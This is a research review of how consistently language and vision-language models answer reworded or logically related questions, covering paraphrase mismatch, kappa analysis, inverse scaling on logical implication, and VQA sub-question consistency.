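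The researchers also report the share of paraphrase sets that received conflicting grades, which reached 47.6% for the smallest Qwen3 model on GSM8K. The reported shares may be too low. The main results give 21% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, but the model's best-case and all-wordings accuracy differ by 27 points, and every question in that gap must have received conflicting grades. The paper's more detailed results imply about 30%. The paper also gives two incompatible sets of all-wordings accuracies for the mathematics problems, so only those for factual questions are safe to use.

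Alibaba's six Qwen3 models allow the cleanest comparison of sizes. Each can answer directly or in a reasoning mode, where it first writes out a long series of steps. The table gives each model's mismatch rate with and without reasoning.

| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.1% / 28.4% | 21.9% / 20.0% | 17.7% / 12.5% | 23.3% / 11.5% |
| 1.7B | 21.8% / 13.7% | 23.1% / 17.7% | 11.4% / 7.2% | 11.9% / 1.6% |
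| 4B | 20.3% / 18.8% | 19.0% / 10.9% | 5.7% / 3.8% | 7.3% / 3.0% |
| 8B | 16.3% / 20.2% | 15.7% / 8.0% | 4.8% / 2.8% | 8.4% / 2.2% |
| 14B | 16.3% / 19.2% | 11.7% / 9.9% | 3.3% / 3.1% | 5.6% / 2.9% |
| 32B | 15.0% / 20.5% | 13.7% / 9.5% | 4.1% / 3.1% | 6.2% / 2.1% |

Without reasoning, mismatch fell with size on three of the benchmarks, mostly before 14 billion parameters. SimpleQA is different because the smallest model declined to answer 90% of the original questions, so its grades had little opportunity to change. Reasoning reduced mismatch at every size on TruthfulQA and both sets of mathematics problems, but increased it in the three largest models on SimpleQA. Working through the steps of a calculation can correct a slip, but it may not help a model recall an obscure fact. The number of graded questions differed between modes (388 and 275 for the 32B model on TruthfulQA), so the two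 figures in a cell don't describe exactly the same questions.

Faghih and colleagues interpret high best-case accuracy as evidence that models have knowledge that some wordings fail to bring out. This is plausible for a question with thousands of possible answers, but a model that switches between two candidate answers will also give the right one for some wording. To bring out such knowledge, they had seven models write paraphrases of SimpleQA questions before answering, and six gave more right answers. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%.

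Bad paraphrases probably cause some of the remaining inconsistency. Human annotators agreed with the filters on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they checked. If the other 7.6% really do differ in meaning and are spread at random, nearly half of the sets contain a bad paraphrase, since each set has about eight paraphrases. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve the paraphrases, the mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, but rose from 17.7% to 18.8% for the smallest Qwen3 model. They conclude that the pattern of results is unchanged. That is true of the weaker models, but bad paraphrases may account for a third to a half of the mismatches in the strongest ones.

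### How much of the gain comes from accuracy

Cohen's kappa can separate the two effects. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if grades were independent across wordings. Faghih and colleagues report the observed disagreement, which is how often two randomly drawn wordings of a question receive different grades. The expected disagreement is calculated from how often the model earns each grade overall. On GSM8K it is 2p(1 − p) for a model with accuracy p, and on TruthfulQA the calculation includes a third grade, "not attempted". The figures below are for Qwen3 without reasoning.

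| Parameters | GSM8K: observed | GSM8K: expected | GSM8K: kappa | TruthfulQA: observed | TruthfulQA: expected | TruthfulQA: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 23% | 49% | 0.53 | 21% | 58% | 0.64 |
| 1.7B | 16% | 35% | 0.54 | 19% | 61% | 0.69 |
| 4B | 12% | 25% | 0.51 | 23% | 66% | 0.65 |
| 8B | 11% | 23% | 0.51 | 15% | 61% | 0.75 |
| 14B | 9% | 20% | 0.54 | 13% | 53% | 0.76 |
| 32B | 9% | 20% | 0.54 | 13% | 54% | 0.76 |

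On GSM8K, disagreement fell from 23% to 9% while kappa hardly changed, so higher accuracy can account for the whole improvement. On TruthfulQA, higher accuracy explains only a small part of the improvement. If kappa had stayed at 0.64, disagreement would have fallen from 21% to about 20%, but it fell to 13%. Nearly all of this additional drop appears between the 4B and 8B models.

The GSM8K result is uncertain because bad paraphrases may hide a real gain in large models. A paraphrase that changes the question tends to produce a disagreement in any model that could solve the original. Large models have few other disagreements, so bad paraphrases lower their kappa the most. The TruthfulQA result is uncertain because kappa also rises if a model becomes reliably right on some questions and reliably wrong on others, and because two different wrong answers to a question receive the same grade.

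GSM8K answers are numbers, so we can check whether wrong answers match. Combining the published figures for grades and numbers suggests that when a model was wrong on two wordings, it gave the same wrong number about a third of the time for the 0.6B model and about two-thirds for the 32B model. Both estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded. Repeated mistakes therefore seem to contribute to the consistency of larger models, even though these models make fewer mistakes.

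### Why the weakest models can be the most consistent

Consistency doesn't rise steadily with accuracy when a comparison includes very weak models. Lunardi and colleagues gave 34 models each multiple-choice question in its original wording and in five paraphrases, and counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same option all six times. The correlation between accuracy and consistency was −0.51 among models with up to 15 billion parameters and 0.79 among larger models. Across all the models, the relationship was U-shaped, with high consistency among the least and the most accurate.

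Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat a simple answer because they don't understand the question, but add that this doesn't explain why the models whose answers change least are also the ones most often wrong. One explanation comes from the six models that probably always chose the same option number. A model that guessed at random would be just as inaccurate, but would choose the same option six times on only about one question in a thousand. So a very weak model can be highly consistent only if it has a default answer. A somewhat better model responds to the question but favors one option only slightly, so a new wording can easily change its choice. Consistency then rises again as models favor the right answers more strongly.

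Model size itself probably does not cause the correlation to reverse. Among models whose size is public, the larger ones in the study all averaged at least 72% accuracy, while the smaller ones ranged from 24% to 79% and included all six models that appeared to choose the same option every time. A large model that always chose option 2 would also lie on the left of the U. The correlations also pool six benchmarks, with a separate point for each model on each benchmark. Mistral Large, the most accurate model, scored 94% on one set of science questions but 74% on the reading-comprehension test RACE, where consistency was particularly low across models. Some of the 0.79 correlation therefore reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks rather than differences between models.

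Declining to answer can also make a model consistent but inaccurate. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B declined at least 95% of the SimpleQA questions. Their mismatch rates were 1.8% and 2.6%, far below GPT-4.1's 13.9%, but each was right less than 1% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4.1. The dip in agreement among the small RoBERTa models may have a similar cause, if the model with the least training data often gave common answers.

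### Tests from 2026

Most of these results come from models that are now old or small. The newest proprietary model that Faghih and colleagues tested was GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. GPT-5.4-mini's near-perfect result on Gu and Chen's passive-voice questions suggests that newer models may rarely be inconsistent on easy rewordings.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They measured whether agents still succeed when instructions are rephrased, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". They divided the success rate with rephrased instructions by the original success rate and capped the result at 1. An agent that completed 80 of 100 tasks, then failed 15 of those and completed 15 others after rephrasing, would get a perfect score, so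 the measure misses the offsetting changes that were so common in question answering. They found that overall reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases, but their overall score also covers repeated runs, tool failures and the agents' confidence in their own work.

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) used a harder test, training a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead another model to answer it wrongly. Stronger models generally made fewer errors on any single paraphrase, but trying several could still produce an error. The test covers only questions that a model originally answered correctly, so it can't detect cases where a paraphrase corrects a wrong answer. Its worst-case failure rate also depends on how many paraphrases are tried, and isn't comparable with a mismatch rate.

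Specialized systems can still change many of their answers when questions are reworded in ordinary ways. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing the questions changed between 8% and 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy, so the inconsistency would not show up in accuracy scores.

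## Where larger models are no more consistent, or less

On ParaRel\* and in most tests of the Qwen3 models, consistency across paraphrases rose with size. Other kinds of consistency don't reliably improve as models grow, and some get worse, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case, using statements linked by a simple logical relation, such as "if this is a flea, it is an insect". In each of three model families, the smallest model satisfied such implications most often and the largest least often.

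### From next-word probabilities to logic

Richardson and colleagues used pre-trained models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to answer questions. Such a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The researchers' framework, ModelLog, turns each possible next token into a statement that is either true or false. For example, the statement that "flea" is a valid way to complete "Ctenocephalides felis is a type of" is true, because Ctenocephalides felis is the cat flea.

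Raw probabilities understate how acceptable a word is, because valid words compete for the same 100%. If ten words are equally good, each gets only 10%. ModelLog therefore multiplies each word's odds by the approximate number of plausible alternatives:

adjusted odds = raw odds × e^H

H is the entropy of the model's most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over them. If ten tokens are equally likely, e^H is 10. Multiplying each token's odds by e^H raises them from 1/9 to 10/9, so its adjusted probability is 10/19, or about 53%.

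The paper's example compares the word "airplane" after "A computer is not an" and after "A computer is an". A small model gives "airplane" a raw probability of 0.55% in the negative sentence, with about 53 plausible alternatives, and 0.003% in the positive one, with about 61. The paper's formula converts these figures to 23% and 0.2%. The paper prints 58% and 0.1%, which do not follow from its formula, but either way "airplane" is far more acceptable in the negative sentence.

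Weighted model counting then scores the logical relation. It treats the statements as independent, multiplies the probabilities within each combination of true and false, and adds up the products for the combinations that satisfy the rule. For the cat flea, the smallest Gemma-3 model (270 million parameters) has adjusted probabilities of 7% for "flea" and 78% for "insect", while the 12-billion-parameter model has 83% and 3%.

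| "Flea" valid? | "Insect" valid? | Rule satisfied? | Gemma-3 270M | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The small model scores 0.98 and the large one 0.19. The small model does well mainly because it gives "flea" very little probability. An implication holds automatically when its premise is false, so a model can pass because it doesn't know what the animal is.

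Implications are also easy to satisfy by chance. Three of the four combinations of true and false satisfy the rule, so a model that assigns each statement a 50% probability scores 0.75. ModelLog corrects for this as Cohen's kappa does, with the chance score in place of expected agreement. The corrected scores are 0.94 for the small model and about −2.2 for the large one.

The main results use a cruder measure, the share of examples on which a model's score exceeds the chance score. A model that guessed, using random numbers between 0 and 1 as its two probabilities, would pass about 60% of the implications on this measure, not 50%.

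### The decline on implication and transitivity

The researchers generated their test suite, PROBCT, from two databases of facts and used a language model to remove false, ambiguous or obscure examples. Two people checked samples of 50 examples, and each accepted at least 88% of those the language model had kept. Every model within a family received the same examples, 369 to 514 for implication and 307 to 486 for transitivity. Transitivity means, for example, that if a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, then a golden retriever is a mammal.

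The table gives pass rates for both tests, then the average adjusted probabilities in the implication test. The last column is the pass rate on a stricter version of that test, which requires both the premise and the conclusion to be true.

| Model | Implication | Transitivity | Premise | Conclusion | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 270M | 80% | 81% | 0.53 | 0.70 | 40% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 65% | 69% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 40% |
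| Gemma-3 4B | 51% | 47% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 43% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 45% | 40% | 0.70 | 0.45 | 41% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 69% | 53% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 61% | 46% | 0.67 | 0.57 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 50% | 35% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 44% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83% | 76% | 0.59 | 0.76 | 52% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75% | 64% | 0.64 | 0.72 | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73% | 61% | 0.66 | 0.69 | 54% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70% | 54% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 58% |
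| Qwen3 14B | 64% | 56% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 53% |

The smallest model in each family did best on both tests. The largest did worst, except that the second-largest Qwen3 model did slightly worse on transitivity.

Richardson and colleagues attribute the decline to a change in how models distribute probability between specific premises and broad conclusions. As models grew, conclusions became less probable in all three families, and premises became more probable in Gemma-3 and, less steadily, in Qwen3. In Gemma-3, the drop in the conclusions' probability had the larger effect. An implication scores 0.84 when the premise and conclusion both have the 270M model's average values. Changing only the premise's value to the 12B model's average lowers the score to 0.79, while changing only the conclusion's lowers it to 0.71, below the chance score.

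The trend does not result from setting the cutoff at the chance score. Because every flea is an insect, coherent probabilities must make the conclusion at least as probable as the premise. The share of examples in which the conclusion was more probable fell from 65% to 30% between the smallest and largest Gemma-3 models, from 45% to 33% in Llama-3, and from 67% to 47% in Qwen3. This condition is stricter than the pass mark, since a premise at 30% and a conclusion at 20% violate it but still score 0.76, just enough to pass.

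### Contradictory beliefs or specific words

A model can give "insect" a low probability without denying that fleas are insects. A biologist asked to complete the sentence would probably write "flea", because it is more informative, and would still agree that the animal is an insect. Larger models may have learned to use the more specific word.

ModelLog's adjustment for competing words does not solve this problem. Suppose a model puts all its probability on the two right answers, with 60% on "flea" and 40% on "insect". The adjusted probabilities are 75% and 57%, the implication scores 0.68, and the model fails. If the percentages were reversed, the implication would score 0.86 and the model would pass.

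The stricter version of the test is better evidence, because a model cannot pass it by rejecting a premise. On this version, the decline disappears in Gemma-3 and Qwen3. The paper lists five implications that the small Gemma-3 model passes and the large one fails. If a model had to accept both statements to pass, the small model would fail all five and the large one would pass three. For "Arbalest is a type of", for example, the large model gives 89% to "crossbow" and 55% to "weapon", while the small model gives 13% to "crossbow".

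Llama-3 is an exception, since its pass rate on the stricter version falls from 61% to 44% as model size increases. Its premises did not become more probable with size, so nothing offset the fall in the probability of its conclusions. The two smaller models also come from a later release than the 8B model, so size may not be the only relevant difference.

Another test in the suite compares words that are about equally specific, such as "mammal" and "reptile". A model passes if it gives exactly one of the two words an adjusted probability above 50% for the same animal. From the smallest model to the largest, the pass rate rose from 49% to 55% in Gemma-3 and from 58% to 66% in Qwen3, but fell from 64% to 60% in Llama-3. Larger models therefore don't seem to be generally worse at keeping categories apart.

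A preference for specific words therefore seems to explain most of the inverse scaling in Gemma-3 and Qwen3, though perhaps not in Llama-3. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. To test whether a model holds contradictory beliefs, researchers could ask it directly whether the cat flea is a flea and whether it is an insect, ideally after training it to answer questions.

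Word choice is less likely to explain the failures on negation. A model should accept a completion after either a sentence or its negation, but not after both. All 12 models passed only 16% to 23% of these examples, with little difference by size, whereas random probabilities would pass half. This shows a lack of improvement with size rather than inverse scaling, and only for pre-trained models with at most 14 billion parameters.

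### Stable internal states and stable selections of facts

Consistency can also refer to what happens inside a model before it answers. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the same 4,411 questions about facts and mathematics, each in its original form and with changes to its wording, format, context or language. The models answered with no randomness in their choice of words.

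The researchers recorded each model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it produced the first token of its answer. They removed shifts common to all questions, such as the effect of switching language, then measured how far a question's state moved when the question's form changed. Their score for this, latent state stability, is 1 if the state does not move and 0.5 if it moves as far as the typical distance between the states of two different questions of the same type. A second score, knowledge topology stability, measures whether questions with similar states still have similar states after the change.

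Between the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 0.784 to 0.811, but latent state stability fell from 0.545 to 0.480 and topology stability from 0.869 to 0.855. The same pattern appeared in OLMo-2 between 13B and 32B. In Llama 3, however, both stability scores rose at every step from 1B to 70B. The largest model in each of the four families had higher latent state stability than the smallest, though in Qwen2.5 the difference was only 0.005. These results are evidence against steady improvement with size, but they don't show a general decline.

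More accurate models were hardly more stable overall. Across the 16 models, accuracy had a correlation of about 0.05 with latent state stability and 0.29 with topology stability, calculated from the published averages. Differences between families explain part of this. For example, the smallest Gemma-3 model had the lowest accuracy in the study but higher latent state stability than any Qwen2.5 model.

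Comparisons of latent state stability across models also depend heavily on how researchers calculate it. When Shi and colleagues stopped dividing by the typical distance between questions, the new ranking of models correlated only 0.23 with the original. When they used only each model's last layer, the correlation was 0.60. The drop between the two Qwen2.5 models might therefore disappear under another reasonable definition.

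The score was of little use for telling which model was more accurate, but it was more informative about a single model's individual answers. For questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in their original form, Shi and colleagues found that the model also answered 83.8% of the changed versions correctly when its internal state was stable, compared with 66.3% when it was not.

Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, tested whether models give similar facts to different users. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as climate change, and varied the user by including descriptions of 100 fictional Americans in the prompts. A program scored how similar the responses were in meaning. Average similarity ranged from 0.67 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for xAI's Grok-4.

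Banyas and colleagues conclude that consistency does not rise predictably with a model's size or recency. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and lighter model from Anthropic, scored 0.873, above the company's Opus 4.1 (0.855) and Sonnet 4.5 (0.832). Alibaba's lightweight Qwen-Turbo scored slightly higher than Qwen3-Max. Developers often keep the sizes of their models secret, so this comparison of products does not test the effect of scale.

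It also differs from the consistency checks discussed so far, because true answers to these requests need not match. A model's answers can cover rising sea levels for one person and record temperatures for another without being false or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave people under 21 simpler answers about border security, with analogies such as showing a library card. This lowered its similarity score, although it may have been a sensible way to address younger readers. The study did not check the answers for factual accuracy.

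Some of the variation did not depend on the user. In a control experiment on one topic, the researchers asked each model the same question 100 times with the same personal description. For 20 of the 25 models, responses to different people were less similar to each other than these repeated responses were. This was true of 14 models when the researchers compared only the names of people, places and organizations. For many models, the user's description seems to have changed the emphasis more than which organizations and places appeared.

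### Less accurate models with steadier answers

In studies that do compare answers, the least accurate model is sometimes the most consistent. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested five models on three sets of 200 medical questions. Each question appeared in five prompt styles, including formal language, plain language and an instruction to act as a physician. Consistency was the share of the five answers that matched the most common one, and the models answered with no randomness. On MedQA, the US licensing questions, the results were:

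| Model | Parameters | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 0.888 | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 0.776 | 49.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.8B | 0.698 | 48.0% |
| Mistral | 7B | 0.800 | 45.0% |
| Meditron | 7B | 0.761 | 30.0% |

Meditron had extra medical training but no training in following instructions, and 23% of its responses contained no valid answer. Among the other four models, Gemma 2 was the most consistent and least accurate on all three question sets. The accuracy gap between Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 on MedQA could be due to chance (p = 0.051), but it was larger and statistically significant on the other two question sets.

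Giving the same answer in all five styles was no sign that Gemma 2 was correct. It did so on 127 of the 200 MedQA questions, but 77 of those answers were wrong and about 50, or 39%, were right. On the remaining questions, its most common answer was right about 41% of the time.

Hariprasad suggests that Gemma 2 may have picked up stable but mistaken habits, such as favoring certain option positions, from the larger model it was trained to imitate. The study did not test this explanation. It also does not isolate the effect of size, because the five models come from different developers and differ in their training. The prompt styles also differ in more than wording. Telling Phi-3 Mini to act as a physician reduced its accuracy on MedQA from 48.0% with the most direct prompt to 26.5%.

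Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) compared four of Meta's OPT models in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* and found that accuracy and consistency moved in opposite directions. The models answered paraphrased questions from TruthfulQA, which are meant to draw out common misconceptions. Between the smallest model (125 million parameters) and the largest (2.7 billion), accuracy, measured by word overlap with reference answers, fell from 40.0 to 35.2. Agreement between answers, as judged by a program that detects paraphrases, rose from 27.7 to 37.6, though it dipped to 17.1 for the second-smallest model. Agreement based on whether the answers implied each other hardly changed, going from 26.1 to 27.4.

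Raj and colleagues concluded that consistency and accuracy do not correlate, but they calculated their correlations across questions within a single model, OPT-2.7B. Consistency did not identify that model's accurate answers, but more consistent models could still be more accurate. GPT-3, a much larger model that the researchers tested on 100 of the questions, was both the most accurate in the study (59.0) and the most consistent (62.2). The accuracy scores are also rough, because a false answer can share many words with a true one.

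*Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, a follow-up with new paraphrases, again found that larger OPT models were more consistent. Agreement rose from 4.1 at 125 million parameters to 24.4 at 6.7 billion, while accuracy showed inverse scaling, falling from 43.3 to 37.8. Models from different developers could have similar accuracy but very different consistency. Llama 2 13B scored 43.2 for accuracy and 20.7 for agreement, while OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 42.1 and 53.9.

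### Effects of the model and of the measure

The decline on implication in PROBCT persists under two other ways of adjusting the probabilities. As Gemma-3 models get larger, their pass rate still falls from 82% to 52% under one and from 84% to 57% under the other, so the trend is more likely to reflect the models themselves than the scoring method. The larger models do give less probability to broad conclusions. Whether this counts as inconsistency depends on the measure, because the implication test penalizes a preference for the specific word and the stricter version largely does not.

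Other results in the same suite change with the scoring method. One test checks that a model does not place a city in two countries. Gemma-3 12B passed 24%, 44% or 59% of these examples, depending on which scoring adjustment the researchers used. The 12B model beat the 1B model by 11 percentage points with the first adjustment and by 17 with the third, but the uncertainty in the 17-point gap was about as large as the gap itself. These figures are too unstable to support a claim about model size.

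How a model produces its answers can also affect consistency more than its size does. In the 2022 study, agreement for OPT-2.7B was 37.6 when the model always chose the most likely word, but 14.2 when it chose with some randomness. Under the first method, the smallest and largest OPT models differed by only about 10 points. In the 2023 study, showing text-davinci-003 several of its earlier answers and asking it to choose one raised agreement from 53.9 to 88.9, while accuracy fell from 42.1 to 41.0. If the prompt or decoding method changes along with the model, researchers cannot attribute the result to size.

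Gemma 2's repeated medical mistakes, by contrast, are a property of the model, because it chose the same wrong option under five different prompts. They are weak evidence about the effect of scale, and they don't show whether larger models' errors on hard questions vary more between attempts (error-incoherence). None of these studies provides good evidence that larger models hold more contradictory beliefs. They show that models can become more accurate without becoming more consistent in every way, even within one model family.

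## Visual questions answered correctly with wrong sub-answers

A vision-language model can answer a question about an image correctly but get a sub-question wrong. A sub-question is a simpler question whose answer helps to settle the main one. *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar et al., 2020) gives the example of a picture of yellow bananas. A model correctly answers that the bananas are ripe enough to eat, but when asked whether they are mostly green or yellow, it answers green. The wrong sub-answer suggests that the model reached the right main answer without using the color of the bananas, perhaps because it tends to answer yes.

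Researchers usually measure this kind of consistency by conditional sub-question accuracy, the share of sub-questions a model answers correctly when it has answered the main question correctly. The table shows results for Pythia, a leading model of 2018, as percentages of all main question and sub-question pairs.

| | Sub-question right | Sub-question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Main question right | 50.05% | 19.73% |
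| Main question wrong | 17.40% | 12.83% |

Pythia's conditional sub-question accuracy, which counts only pairs with a correct main answer, is 50.05 / (50.05 + 19.73) = 71.7%. Its ordinary sub-question accuracy, which counts all pairs, is 50.05 + 17.40 = 67.5%. Both answers are right or both are wrong in 62.9% of pairs. This is the nearest equivalent to agreement, which doesn't strictly apply because the two questions have different answers.

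When Pythia answered the main question correctly, it got 28% of the sub-questions wrong. It got 33% of all sub-questions wrong, so it would have made these errors about as often if its answers to main questions and sub-questions had been unrelated, although Selvaraju and colleagues present the 28% as a problem of consistency. More strikingly, every sub-answer was wrong in 9% of the cases where the main answer was right.

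Unlike the consistency checks described earlier, conditional sub-question accuracy requires an answer key for both questions, so it cannot replace accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. It can help researchers study how a model reaches its answers. It also tends to rise with sub-question accuracy, much as higher accuracy alone raises other measures of consistency.

### Building VQA-Introspect

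Selvaraju and colleagues took their main questions from VQA, a large collection of questions about photographs, and divided them into two groups. Perception questions are only about what is visible, such as whether there is a cat or what a sign says. Reasoning questions, such as whether a building is a home or a hotel, also require background knowledge or logic.

The researchers used rules based on question wording to pick out 18% of the collection as probable reasoning questions. Crowdworkers then checked these, and the researchers dropped questions whose answers people disagreed on. For yes-or-no questions, at least eight of ten people had to give the same answer. About 13% of the collection remained.

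For each reasoning question, three workers wrote the perception questions they thought someone would need to answer first, along with the answers. The resulting dataset, VQA-Introspect, has about 239,000 sub-questions for 77,000 main questions.

The researchers tested whether the sub-questions contained enough information to answer the main questions by giving other workers the sub-questions and their answers without the picture. A majority of the workers answered 89.3% of the main questions correctly, compared with 52% when they had neither the picture nor the sub-questions. The researchers did not test whether each sub-question was necessary, because workers would have had to imagine every other way of reaching the answer.

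### Training with SQuINT and SOrT

The same researchers then used VQA-Introspect to train Pythia further. Their simpler method added the sub-questions to its training data. Their other method, SQuINT, also penalized differences between the model's attention weights for a main question and those for its sub-question. These weights determine how much each part of the image influences the answer, so the penalty was meant to make the model use the same parts of the image to judge ripeness as to judge color.

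*SOrT-ing VQA Models* (Dharur, Tendulkar et al., 2020) compares the parts of the network that contributed to each answer instead of the parts of the image. Its method, SOrT, calculates how much each artificial neuron in one layer contributed. It then trains the model to make these contributions more similar between a main question and its sub-question than between the main question and an irrelevant question about the same picture. For the main question "Was this taken in the daytime?", the sub-question might be "Is the sky bright?" and the irrelevant question "Is the train moving?"

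The table gives the results of both studies. The two middle columns come from the published versions of the two-by-two table above.

| Study and training | Conditional sub-question accuracy | Sub-question accuracy | Sub-question accuracy when main answer wrong | Accuracy on all VQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selvaraju: Pythia | 71.7% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 65.0% |
| Selvaraju: with sub-questions added | 76.2% | 72.6% | 64.3% | 64.6% |
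| Selvaraju: with SQuINT | 76.8% | 73.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% |
| Dharur: Pythia | 71.8% | 67.8% | 58.1% | 65.0% |
| Dharur: with SQuINT | 75.1% | 71.7% | 63.4% | 64.8% |
| Dharur: with SOrT | 78.4% | 74.9% | 67.1% | 64.1% |

SQuINT raised conditional sub-question accuracy by about 5 points in the first study and 3 in the second, with little change in overall accuracy. SOrT raised conditional sub-question accuracy by 6.5 points but lowered both overall accuracy and accuracy on reasoning questions by about one point. Dharur and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because SOrT discourages models from memorizing common answers, which are sometimes correct.

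Both methods seem mainly to have taught Pythia to answer sub-questions. Sub-question accuracy rose at least as much as the conditional measure, and it rose most where the main answer was wrong. The gap between the second and fourth columns narrowed from 14 points to 12 with SQuINT in the first study and to 11 with SOrT, whereas one would expect it to widen if training had tied the two answers more closely. Most of SQuINT's gain came from the added sub-questions, and matching the attention weights contributed less than a point.

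Selvaraju and colleagues also measured consistency on a balanced set of sub-questions, meant to stop models from scoring well by giving common answers. Consistency on this set was 75.7% for Pythia and 75.8% with SQuINT. The apparent improvement from SQuINT may therefore have come largely from learning which answers the crowdworkers tended to give.

### Other explanations for a wrong sub-answer

A right main answer and a wrong sub-answer need not contradict each other. The test with crowdworkers showed that the correct sub-answers are usually enough to infer the main answer, not that all of them are necessary. One main question in VQA-Introspect asks whether a giraffe is at a zoo, and one of its sub-questions asks whether the grass is shorter than three inches. A model that misjudges the grass can still recognize the zoo by its fence. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a model could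 likewise use a banana's black spots to tell that it is ripe, though they consider a shortcut or luck more likely.

They regard the opposite case, a right sub-answer with a wrong main answer, as a clear failure of reasoning. But the crowdworkers saw all the sub-answers together, while the table counts them one at a time, so a model may get one sub-question right and still lack another fact it needs to answer the main question.

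Some apparent failures come from ambiguous sub-questions. The researchers required people to agree on the answers to the main questions, but the workers who wrote the sub-questions also supplied the answers to them. For a picture of a boy eating whipped cream, the listed answer to "What food is on the plate?" is "dessert", so a model that answers "cream" could be marked wrong. A model might also detect the right color but fail to connect it with the word "yellow", which is a language mistake rather than a visual one.

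The remaining explanation is that the model takes a shortcut, relying on the question's wording or on common answers instead of the picture. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested for this by progressively blurring the images in twelve benchmarks. A substantial fraction of three models' answers stayed the same at every level of blurring and still earned credit. These answers could not have depended on the fine detail that the blurring removed.

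Kanade and Ganu (2025), in *Do You See Me*, looked for mistakes in models' written reasoning on 150 picture puzzles from intelligence tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in this part of the study, solving 41% of the puzzles, but it misdescribed the picture in 29% of its correct solutions. That is only about 18 of 62 solutions, and a misdescribed detail may not have mattered to the puzzle.

### Questions that strictly follow from one another

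*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) avoids much of this ambiguity by using generated pictures. Its benchmark, BedBench, shows two opposite sides of objects made of 10 to 15 colored blocks. One task is to count the blocks of each color. The correct counts determine the answers to other tasks, such as naming the most common colors or giving the total number of blocks, so researchers can check a model's other answers against its own counts without an answer key.

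Twelve openly available models named the colors most common in their own counts for only 21.6% of the objects, compared with 2.4% when the researchers shuffled the answers between objects. The models' answers for the total number of blocks matched the sum of their own counts no more often than chance.

Inaccurate counting was only one of the causes. After training on 800 examples, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B counted every color correctly for 68.6% of objects, up from 3.0%. But even when all its counts were correct, the trained model named the most common colors correctly from the picture only 40.8% of the time, compared with 99.4% when it received the same counts as text.

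*Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same kind of failure with charts. Four models extracted the information from a chart, solved the problem from a correct written version of that information, and answered directly from the chart. For between 40.2% and 75.6% of the questions they got wrong when answering directly, the models succeeded at both of the other tasks. Conditional sub-question accuracy would miss these failures because it ignores questions whose main answer is wrong.

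The evidence on scale is thin. BedBench includes five sizes of Qwen3.5, whose accuracy without written reasoning was:

| Parameters | Counts right, for colors present | All color counts right | Most common colors right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 44.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2B | 26.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4B | 35.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| 9B | 15.4% | 0.0% | 22.2% |
| 27B | 48.2% | 3.0% | 18.0% |

The larger models were better at naming the most common colors, but counting did not improve steadily with size. The 9B model never got all the counts for an object right, so every time it named the most common colors correctly, at least one of its counts was wrong. Rough counts can be enough to identify the most common color, so the correct answers do not necessarily contradict the wrong counts. The smallest model's high score for individual counts may come from answering "one" very often, since the colors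 present had only 1.48 blocks on average. These accuracy figures do not show whether larger models' answers fit their own counts better.

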